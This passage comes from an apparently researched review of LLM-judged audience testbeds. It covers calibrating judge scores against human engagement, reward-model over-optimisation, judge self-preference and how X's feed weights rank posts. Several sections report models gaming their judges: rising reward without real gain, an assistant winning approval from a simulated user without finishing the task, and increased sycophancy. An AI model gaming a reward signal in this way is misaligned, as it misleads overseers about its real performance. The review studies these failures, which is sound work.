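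The Upworthy result means that personas can make a judge worse at predicting engagement. El and Zou's audience consisted entirely of film-character personas, with no generic reader for comparison, so their data can't show whether the personas helped or hurt. Their audience was not necessarily as poor a guide as Maiorano's panel, because their personas were different and compared two posts directly, and likes may be easier or harder to predict than clicks on headlines from more than a decade ago. Maiorano, who declares a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, also does not conclude that personas are harmful in general.

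There is a little evidence about gpt-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used for their audience. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) found that the model's uncorrected predictions got the direction of one headline effect right but only about two-fifths of its size. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) had the model rate headlines for clarity in 183 Upworthy tests, and estimated that skipping a live test would require a lead of 134 points on the 100-point rating scale, so no headline qualified. This is weak evidence against gpt-4o-mini as a judge of engagement, because the clearest headline is not always the one people click on.

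### How well people do

People also find it hard to pick the winning headline, so a judge that is right in half the tests may be better than it sounds. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested both models and people on Upworthy headlines. GPT-4 picked the winner in 38% to 40% of tests, compared with 33% for guessing. A small Llama model reached 46.9% after fine-tuning on thousands of other Upworthy tests. Both models are now old, and the data included tests without clear winners, which probably lowered the scores.

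They also surveyed 541 students, using pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly. The students chose the headline with more clicks 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in the other, no better than chance. However, they were asked which headline they found more attractive, not which had won more clicks. El and Zou's personas also had to express their own preferences. The students may have had different tastes from Upworthy's readers, or people may not click on the headlines they call attractive in a survey.

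People do better at predicting what others will share. In *The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014), 106 people saw pairs of tweets by the same author on the same topic and guessed which had spread more widely. On average, they were right 61.3% of the time. Thirty-nine people judged each pair, and the majority was right 73% of the time.

Voting improved the result because people made different mistakes, so a panel that runs on one language model may gain much less from it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes tests by Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of this kind. A Gemini model voted at least 16 times on which of two versions of a web page had persuaded more visitors to buy or sign up. Across 330 real tests, its choices were barely better than chance, and 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. A larger Gemini model did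 no better.

In a follow-up, the panel's unanimous choices matched those from an earlier run in all 31 tests the two runs shared, yet they identified the winner no more often than chance. So agreement within El and Zou's panel of 20, or between repeated runs, would not be evidence that the panel was right. Fifteen human experts also scored at chance on Squoosh's tests, and their opinions were together equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

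### How simulated users react

Whether a simulated audience penalises a false claim depends on how readily the audience objects, and most of the evidence on this comes from conversations with AI assistants.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models. Both played the same airline or shop customers and dealt with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were usually more cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

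The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract, which describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for completing the task. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues caution that each new setting needs its own comparison with people, and social media differs a great deal from customer service. Leniency would affect El and Zou's votes only if the judge were more lenient towards one kind of post, such as posts with invented figures, because an equal bonus for both posts cancels out.

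Some simulated users object more than people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated and real users' replies in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. After a challenge, the simulator's pushback also depended much more on whether the assistant was correct. It disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, while real users disputed 19% and 24%.

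If simulated social-media readers behave like this, they will punish the falsehoods they recognise more harshly than real readers would, and a testbed will understate how much engagement those falsehoods could get. But El and Zou's readers could seldom recognise an invented number. Simulators also differ. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users in how they responded to challenges and endorsements.

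In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), Schwager, Münker and colleagues had small models predict how 650 users of X had replied to a post. They scored each prediction by its distance in meaning from the real reply, from 0 (the same) to 2. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had an average distance of 0.615 when given no information about the user, 0.513 when given a biography and 0.428 when given the user's earlier replies. With only a biography, its replies were also almost five times too long. These biographies were probably better than most personas in testbeds, because another model had written them from the users' own comments. Schwager and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict likes.

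### What people say they would share

A judge that perfectly matched people's survey answers would still be wrong about their behaviour wherever the two differ. In *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared survey answers with Twitter shares for 67 political headlines, some true and some false. For each headline, they compared the percentage of 993 survey participants who said they would consider sharing it with the number of times Twitter users had shared it. The correlation was 0.44, so the survey answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in sharing (on a logarithmic scale). An increase of 20 percentage points in willingness to share a headline corresponded to about ten times as many shares on Twitter.

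This is much better than the students' result on Upworthy headlines, probably because the task was easier. The political headlines were about different stories, and some stories are far more popular than others. The students had to choose between two headlines for the same article. El and Zou's audience also compared two posts about one article, so it faced the harder task.

False headlines were shared less than true ones both in the survey and on Twitter, but the correlation between falsehood and sharing was stronger in the survey (−0.54) than on Twitter (−0.34). With so few headlines, the difference could be due to chance, though people may plausibly be more careful in a survey than in a feed. Some participants had also read in their instructions that a fact-checking website had checked most of the headlines, which may have made them more careful.

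A testbed is meant to show what happens when the wording of a post changes, so it also needs survey answers and behaviour to change together. Mosleh and colleagues warn that an intervention that changes survey answers may not change what people share on Twitter. At least one intervention has changed both. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* cites an earlier study in which having people first rate the accuracy of a headline had similar effects on stated sharing in two online samples and on actual sharing in a Twitter field experiment. *Who Shares Fake News?* (2022) accepts that stated and actual sharing are related, but points out that surveys have difficulty reproducing a real timeline, where each post competes with many others for attention.

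## Correcting a judge with human data, and training against it

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if researchers know how its scores relate to what people do. If its predicted click rates were always twice the real ones, halving them would correct them. Calibration is a more general version of this correction. Researchers use posts that have both judge scores and human responses to learn how to convert the scores into predicted responses. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren at Spotify, shows when the converted scores give the right answer about people.

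### Converting scores into human responses

Their setting is an experiment with two versions of something, such as two headlines. Let W be 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. X is background information (for example, the length of the headline), J is the judge's score and Y is the human response. P is 0 for the data that include human responses and 1 for the new data, which have only judge scores. The calibration function is the average human response to items with the same background and the same score:

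**μ(x, j) = E[Y | X = x, J = j, P = 0]**

Here E stands for an average, and the conditions after the bar state which cases it covers.

One of the method's two assumptions is surrogacy, which means that the new version affects people only through what the judge's score captures. Formally, once X and J are known, W carries no further information about Y. In El and Zou's testbed, the new version would be a post by the trained model. Suppose this post contains an invented death toll and gets the same score as an accurate post, but some readers know the real number and scroll past. Surrogacy then fails, because two posts with the same score get different human responses.

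Comparability means that scores map to responses in the same way in the new setting as in the old one. The human data must also cover the combinations of background and score that occur in the new data. A mapping learned from Upworthy's readers in 2014 might not hold for a different audience today.

If both assumptions hold, the average effect on people, τ, is

**τ = E[μ(X, J) | P = 1, W = 1] − E[μ(X, J) | P = 1, W = 0]**

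Researchers have the judge score both versions, convert each score with μ, and subtract one version's average from the other's. The judge doesn't have to score exactly as people do, because μ corrects for differences in scale and level.

Language models add a complication, as the same prompt can produce a different score each time. If the calibration is a straight line, this randomness shrinks the estimated effect to a fraction R of its true size:

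**R = V / (V + σ²/K)**

V is the variation in the judge's long-run average scores among items with the same background, σ² is the random variation between repeated scores of the same item, and K is the number of scores averaged per item. When σ² equals V, using a single score recovers half the effect, and averaging ten recovers 91%. Averaging does not reduce the judge's consistent errors.

### Question headlines at Upworthy

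Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 tests from the Upworthy archive in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They predicted each headline's click rate ten times with gpt-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used as their judge, and averaged the predictions. They found no sign that the model had memorised the headlines. Among real visitors, the click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the question headlines.

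| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.00116 | 100% | – |
| Judge, uncorrected | −0.00045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Judge, linear calibration | −0.00056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Judge, random forest | −0.00079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Judge, boosted trees | −0.00072 | 62% | 1.4 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, so they can learn nonlinear relationships. According to the abstract, calibration of this kind "closes the gap", but this is true only in the sense that the remaining difference could be due to chance. The best estimate still misses about a third of the human effect. Its gap has a standard error of about 0.0003, so the data are also compatible with a gap of nearly 0.001, which is most of that effect.

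This was also a favourable case, because the human data used for calibration came from the same website and included other tests of question headlines. A company that wants to know how people would react to posts from a newly trained model has no such data at first.

### Passing a test on old treatments

Researchers can check surrogacy on past experiments. If it holds and they have estimated μ well, the converted scores should match the average human response to each version:

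**E[Y | W = w, P = 0] = E[μ(X, J) | W = w, P = 0], for w = 0 and w = 1**

They estimate μ from some of the human data, apply the estimate to the rest, and test whether the average error differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, that is evidence against either surrogacy or their estimate of μ.

On the Upworthy data, Persson and colleagues learned μ from the earliest 80% of the question tests and checked it on the latest 20%. The linear calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero. The random forest and boosted trees passed, with average errors 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors from zero. But this version of the check pooled questions with other headlines, so it could miss errors in opposite directions in the two groups.

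Passing shows only that the data did not expose a problem with the old treatments. If every past experiment compared headline styles, the judge might capture readers' reactions to style well, but the data would contain nothing about how readers react to invented casualty figures. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which a new treatment affects people by a route that the judge's score misses. The calibrated estimate is off by 0.14 when the true effect is 0.72. The illustration is not very clean, because the estimate for the old treatment is off by 0.12 when the true effect is only 0.30. But the argument doesn't depend on the simulation, because no amount of data on old treatments can rule out a new route of influence.

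They conclude that experiments on language models are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new treatments, where replacing human participants would save the most. For these treatments, they recommend weighing the cost of a small human pilot against the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Choosing the better of two drafts

The judge's scores in El and Zou's testbed determine which posts the model learns from, so scoring mistakes affect what the model writes next. This doesn't happen in an ordinary headline test, where the judge scores text that someone wrote without using its scores.

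Selection alone already makes the judge's scores too optimistic. Suppose a model writes two drafts and keeps the one with the higher score. Measure judge scores and human responses in standard deviations from their own averages. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is on average 1/√π, or 0.56, above the mean. If scores and human responses are also jointly normal with correlation ρ, a post with score s has an expected human response of ρs. With a correlation of 0.35, the gain among people is

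**0.35 × 0.56 ≈ 0.20**

So the judge's scores improve by 0.56 standard deviations and the human response by 0.20. Much of the winner's lead comes from features that raise the judge's score but not the human response.

The correlation of 0.35 is invented, but Maiorano's headline experiment gives some idea of realistic values. In that experiment, the Kendall correlation between scores and click rates was 0.08 for the panel and 0.34 for the generic reader. If the scores and click rates were jointly normal, these would correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.13 and 0.51, and to human gains of 0.07 and 0.29.

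Calibration can easily correct this as long as the correlation stays the same. Choosing the best of 100 drafts would raise the judge's score by about 2.5 standard deviations and the human response by about 0.9, which is still 35% as much, so calibration would predict the human gain correctly in both cases. But repeated training can change the correlation by moving the model towards text unlike anything in the human data.

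Persson and colleagues give a worst-case limit on the error from a poor match between the old and new data:

**error ≤ 2B(TV₀ + TV₁)**

B is the largest possible human response. TV₀ and TV₁ measure how much the mix of backgrounds and scores differs between the two datasets for the old and new versions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Between the early and late Upworthy tests, both were about 0.82, so the limit was 3.3, even though a difference in click rates can't exceed 1. The actual discrepancy was at most 0.00013. When the match is poor, the error can still be small, but the formula gives no useful guarantee.

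### When a higher score stops helping

In the next stage, which researchers call over-optimisation, the judge's score keeps rising with further training while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard early experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels were expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

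At first, both the small model's score and the true score went up. Later, the true score fell while the small model's score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved with the KL divergence, which compares its output probabilities before and after optimisation and is 0 if nothing has changed. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the true score when the small model picks the best of n answers is roughly

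**gain = d(α − βd)**

α reflects how useful the small model's score is at the start, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. More data and larger reward models reduced the damage.

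Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. In Persson and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of comparability. Random errors in the judge don't explain the fall, because in the example with two drafts the human response always rises with the judge's score, only more slowly.

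El and Zou's training was probably too mild to reach this stage. Picking the better of two drafts gives a KL divergence of only 0.19, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. Fine-tuning on the winners might move a model further than 0.19, especially with text feedback, and El and Zou don't report the distance. But they trained for only one pass through the data, and their human shoppers preferred the trained model's descriptions by about as much as the simulated customers did. If the shoppers had agreed with the judge only as weakly as in the example, their preference would probably have been closer to two points than six. The shoppers' preference is therefore some evidence that the model didn't heavily exploit the judge, though only for sales.

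A company that trained for much longer could get a different result. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an example from legal reasoning in which training rewarded surface features of the answers. The average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separately trained reward model. These methods are closer to what El and Zou did. The paper's measure of truth was again a language model, GPT-4.

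More human data would help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true qualities of possible answers are normally distributed:

**gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on the smaller term in the braces, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit without more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, raises the data term's contribution by only about 40%. The best gains followed the predicted pattern closely, but the experiments used a large reward model in place of people,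 and selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model.

### Exploiting a simulated user

Simulated users can have quirks that a model learns to exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who agrees with the assistant's errors. An assistant trained against that user can earn approval without completing the task.

One partial safeguard is to use different judges for training and testing, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does. El and Zou used gpt-4o-mini for both. A second judge would be an easy check to add, though two language models may share the same mistakes.

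*MIMESIS* (2026) proposes evaluating simulated users by how closely they resemble people and by how well a model trained against them does with other users. MIMESIS is a simulator trained on human conversations. In eight environments, agents trained against it did better than agents trained against GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users. This suggests that the choice of simulator matters a lot, but all nine test users were also language models.

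### The judge's taste in writing

A taste shared by language models is a particular concern because people may not share it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models and people choose between two product descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the language models chose it 89% of the time and people 36%. The difference was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% for models, 61% for people) and film summaries (70% and 58%). When the older GPT-3.5 had written the model's version of the film summaries, models and people chose it about equally often.

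The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of text, who could also state no preference. The human-written texts were also probably stronger than an average social-media post. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts.

More recent models still favour their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, they calculated

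**self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author**

A positive value means the model that wrote the answer ranked it closer to first place than the other models did. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model does not get a high value just for writing good answers. The average was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models had positive values, from 0.32 to 2.94. Hiding the names did not remove the effect, which suggests the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. They also tended to prefer longer answers. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their comparison with physicians, so the results show disagreement between models but not how far each one departs from expert opinion.

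*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments, which stand in for the actual quality of the answers. It identifies text style as one factor that affects self-preference.

In El and Zou's main experiments, one model wrote both drafts, so the judge never compared its own writing with someone else's. A general preference for machine-written text would therefore cancel out, but any preference for drafts that happen to resemble gpt-4o-mini's style would remain.

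### Better predictions can make a worse teacher

One might try to solve these problems by choosing the judge that predicts human engagement most accurately. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested something close to this with Reddit votes. They trained a small Llama model on about 400,000 comments to predict which ones would succeed. A comment succeeded if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it replied to.

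One version of this judge received only the conversation, while the other also received the name of the community and the time of posting. When comparing a random successful comment with a random unsuccessful one, the version with the extra information ranked the successful comment higher 77.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the version without it. Scott and Roberts then used each judge to train two language models with about a billion parameters each.

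| Model | Measure | Before training | Judge with conversation only | Judge with community and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B | Stereotype bias (lower is better) | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon-1B | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B | Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
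| Pythia-1B | Humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B | Stereotype bias (lower is better) | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Pythia-1B | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia-1B | Sycophancy (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

For Falcon, the more accurate judge gave worse results on all four measures. For Pythia, it gave worse results on two and better results on two, though one of these better results is a negative toxicity score, which is hard to interpret. The evidence for the general claim is therefore thin, but the proposed explanation makes sense. A comment's community and timing help predict its score, but knowing that a comment was posted on a busy evening doesn't help a writer improve its wording, so a judge can become more accurate without learning more about the effect of the words.

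There is also a theoretical reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly. Accuracy here means only that the answers are ranked in the right order. A judge might rank every post correctly but score them all between 0.500 and 0.501, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no difference in reward to learn from. A less accurate judge with more widely spread scores can be more effective. This matters less for El and Zou's method, which keeps the winner regardless of the margin.

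KARMA's judge learned from real people's votes, so its results also bear on whether the loss of accuracy in testbeds occurs only with simulated audiences. When Scott and Roberts used the text-only judge to train six models on ordinary chat conversations, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their abstract calls this decline consistent across all conditions, but when the training conversations came from Reddit, only three models got worse and all three Pythia models improved. Scott and Roberts also didn't test a meaningless reward for comparison, so some of the decline may come from further training of any kind. Five of the six models trained on ordinary chat became less toxic, even though they did worse on TruthfulQA.

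### How judge errors affect measured harm

A weak judge can either exaggerate or understate harm. Suppose posts vary in how much invented content they contain. Let a be the correlation between the amount of invention and the judge's score, and b the correlation between the amount of invention and the human response. If all three quantities are jointly normal, choosing the better of two drafts raises invention on average by 0.56a standard deviations when the judge chooses, and by 0.56b when human engagement decides. The testbed overstates the increase if a is larger than b and understates it if b is larger. If a is positive and b is negative, invention rises in the testbed but would fall with real readers.

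The overall correlation between judge and people, ρ, does not settle which of these is the case. It only restricts b to the range

**aρ ± √((1 − a²)(1 − ρ²))**

If a judge has ρ = 0.9, far better than any in the headline tests, and a is 0.2, then b can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. Real engagement could therefore discourage invention, or encourage it up to about three times as strongly as the judge does.

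The testbed could plausibly err in either direction. El and Zou's judge, which was not given the news article, may have rewarded invented figures that informed readers would reject. But if personas that dislike clickbait vote against sensational posts that real people would click on, a model trained on actual clicks could become more sensational than the testbed suggests.

Researchers could estimate b directly by showing people pairs of posts that differ only in whether a number is real or invented. They would probably learn more about disinformation in the testbed from responses to a few hundred such pairs than from a large improvement in the judge's overall accuracy.

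## Ranking algorithms and what they select for

El and Zou's judges read every post, so a post needed only their votes to win. On a deployed platform, a ranking algorithm first decides which posts each user sees, mostly by predicting how that user would respond to them.

### How a feed works

Platforms have to select which posts to show each user. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter carries about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The review explains that platforms rank by engagement for commercial reasons. They sell advertising, so they want people to stay, but a computer can't use the goal of keeping people entertained to choose between two posts for a particular user. Clicks, likes and viewing time are more useful because the platform can record and predict them.

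X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented because it has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the description released with the May version (X, 2026), the feed starts with two pools of candidate posts. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other holds posts chosen by a model, which converts the user's history and every post on the platform into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The software drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

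A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. It gives a probability for each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, pressing "not interested" and reporting it. The software combines them into one number:

**score = Σ wₖ × pₖ**

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

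If one author has several posts among the candidates, the software then lowers the scores of the repeats. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed after a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts. What the user does with them is added to the history that the model uses for its next predictions. X has removed nearly all hand-written rules about relevance, so the model estimates a post's relevance from past behaviour.

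The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, whereas El and Zou's personas compared two posts side by side. Posts still compete for a limited number of places. If a small change in wording lifts a post just above the cut-off for many users, its views can multiply. The same change may make no difference to a post that was far above or below the cut-off. A win rate of 57.5% against another post therefore can't be converted directly into views.

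### Two posts and three sets of weights

Take the news page from the first section, with two versions of its post about the factory fire. Post A is accurate. Post B overstates the number of injured, which irritates some readers into replying. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10:

**A: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.002) = 0.07**

**B: (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.006) = 0.09**

Post B ranks higher although fewer people would like it. Now suppose the platform also subtracts 50 times the probability of a report, which is 0.0001 for A and 0.001 for B:

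**A: 0.07 − (50 × 0.0001) = 0.065**

**B: 0.09 − (50 × 0.001) = 0.04**

| | Likes only | Likes and replies | Likes, replies and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.065 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Ranked first | A | B | A |

The readers behave the same way in all three columns, and only the company's weights differ. Without a penalty for reports, the posts tie when a reply has a weight of 5. With a reply weight of 10, they tie when the penalty is about 22. A panel like El and Zou's, which has to choose which post it would like, would probably pick A every time.

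### The weights at X

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as a like. The weights have kept changing. In December, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick) put a like at 0.708 points and a share, which includes copying the link, at 20, about 28 times as much. The weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, so a 0.1% chance that the user will press it cancels out a 7.9% chance of a like.

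Mick is one user who reads each release with the help of a language model, so these figures are less reliable than an official account would be. But large weights on rarer actions are not new. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* took the weights Twitter published in 2023 at face value. By those weights, one reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes.

Public code also doesn't prove what the company's servers run. Mick found that at least one switch inside the ranking system is missing from the public code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the platform's owner, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the code. In October, Musk announced that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm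 Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). A testbed that copied X's rule in August would have been somewhat out of date by December.

### What authors gain from a change in wording

Suppose an author adds an invented figure to a post, and this changes the probability of action k by Δpₖ. The post's score rises if

**Σ wₖ × Δpₖ > 0**

El and Zou's audience provides information about only the likes term of this sum. With the example weights, a figure that lowers the probability of a like by 0.02 still increases the sum if it raises the probability of a reply by more than 0.002, and angry corrections count as replies. But if the figure also raises the probability of a report by 0.0004, the penalty reduces the sum by as much as the lost likes did.

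So the company partly chooses which human response matters to an author. With the same readers, b, the previous section's correlation between invention and human engagement, can be negative if engagement is measured in likes and positive if it is measured by a weighted score. The ranking rule sets the selection pressure on authors because it determines which kinds of post reach an audience and so are worth writing again.

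Authors pay attention to how posts are ranked. Two weeks after the August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how native video, chains of replies and penalties for links affect their reach. According to Mick, X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and says that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score. Mick could not confirm that this change is already in force. If it is, post B might lose its advantage without anyone reporting it.

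### Simulated platforms with feeds

Some societies of simulated users do include a feed. In an early example, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg and colleagues built three versions of a platform and based the users' personas on a survey of American voters. The simulated users read and shared news articles and commented on each other's messages. The first version showed them the most liked and commented posts from accounts they followed, and the second showed them posts from everyone. The third used a "bridging" algorithm, which favoured posts liked by users with opposing political views. It produced more constructive and less toxic conversation between supporters of different parties than the other two. All three versions had the same kind of simulated users, so the feed alone changed what they wrote to each other.

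A later simulation made ranking look less important. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, had gpt-4o-mini, the model behind El and Zou's audience, play 500 users who could post about news headlines, repost and follow each other over 10,000 steps. They measured political separation with the E–I index:

**E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)**

The E-I index is (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of follows between users in different political groups and I is the number within groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8% of follows were between groups. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11 on average but only 0.01 in one run.

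Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, their basic platform used a simple one to choose five of the ten posts in each timeline. It selected posts from strangers, favouring those with more reposts, while the other five posts came from followed accounts. One of the six remedies they tested gives better evidence for the conclusion, because it showed the strangers' posts chronologically instead.

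| Version of the platform | Followers of the most followed user | Reposts of the most reposted post |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 |
| Preference for less-reposted posts | 132 | 121 |
| More posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 |
| Preference for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 |
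| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 |

Ordering posts by time cut the Gini coefficients to 0.51 and 0.73, so engagement ranking had caused much of the inequality, though a good deal remained. Chronological order did not reduce political separation, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Favouring empathy and reasoning reduced separation the most, but the index only moved to −0.74, meaning about 13% of follows crossed a political line. Echo chambers in this simulation therefore do not depend on engagement ranking.

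But these results may depend on gpt-4o-mini. If the model's stereotype of a Republican is someone who nearly always follows other Republicans, the simulated network will split by party under any feed. Hiding the biographies made little difference, which counts against the simplest version of this objection, but users' posts can also reveal their politics. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other language models, which might share the same stereotypes. The simulated users also seem to have been far more active than people. Reposts made up 52.5% of their actions and new posts 47.4%, so they almost never read a post and did nothing.

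Larooij and Törnberg treat the remedies' disappointing effects as upper bounds because they applied each remedy in a more extreme form than a company would accept. But the four remedies that changed the feed affected only posts from strangers, which made up half of every timeline. A live ranking algorithm also orders posts from followed accounts, so a real change could have a larger effect than the simulated one.

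### What live feeds select

Two studies compared Twitter's engagement-based feed in 2023 with a chronological one for the same users. In one of them, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown to each of 806 people, mixed them together and had that person rate them. Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

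Milli and colleagues asked readers whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Tweets chosen by the algorithm scored slightly higher overall than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. When the researchers ranked the same tweets by readers' stated wishes, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

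*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 268,000 posts from each of X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts gained more share than liberal ones.

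These results make it plausible that engagement ranking helps divisive posts, but not that hostility makes readers engage more with any given post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, while very hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This analysis doesn't contradict the audit, because it was exploratory and covered a different year, when the ranking system was probably different. But it suggests that some of readers' apparent preference for hostile posts could be a preference for political ones.

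These studies also did not measure invented facts, which El and Zou's disinformation probe detects. A feed with fewer posts from news organisations may well contain more errors, but nobody has shown this with the data above.

Exposure can also affect engagement more than preference does. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment around the 2020 US election that showed some participants fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. They interacted with the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate than the control group did, but their total interactions with such posts fell. A judge-scored testbed measures something like the rate but has no equivalent of the total.

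### What happens when someone changes the feed

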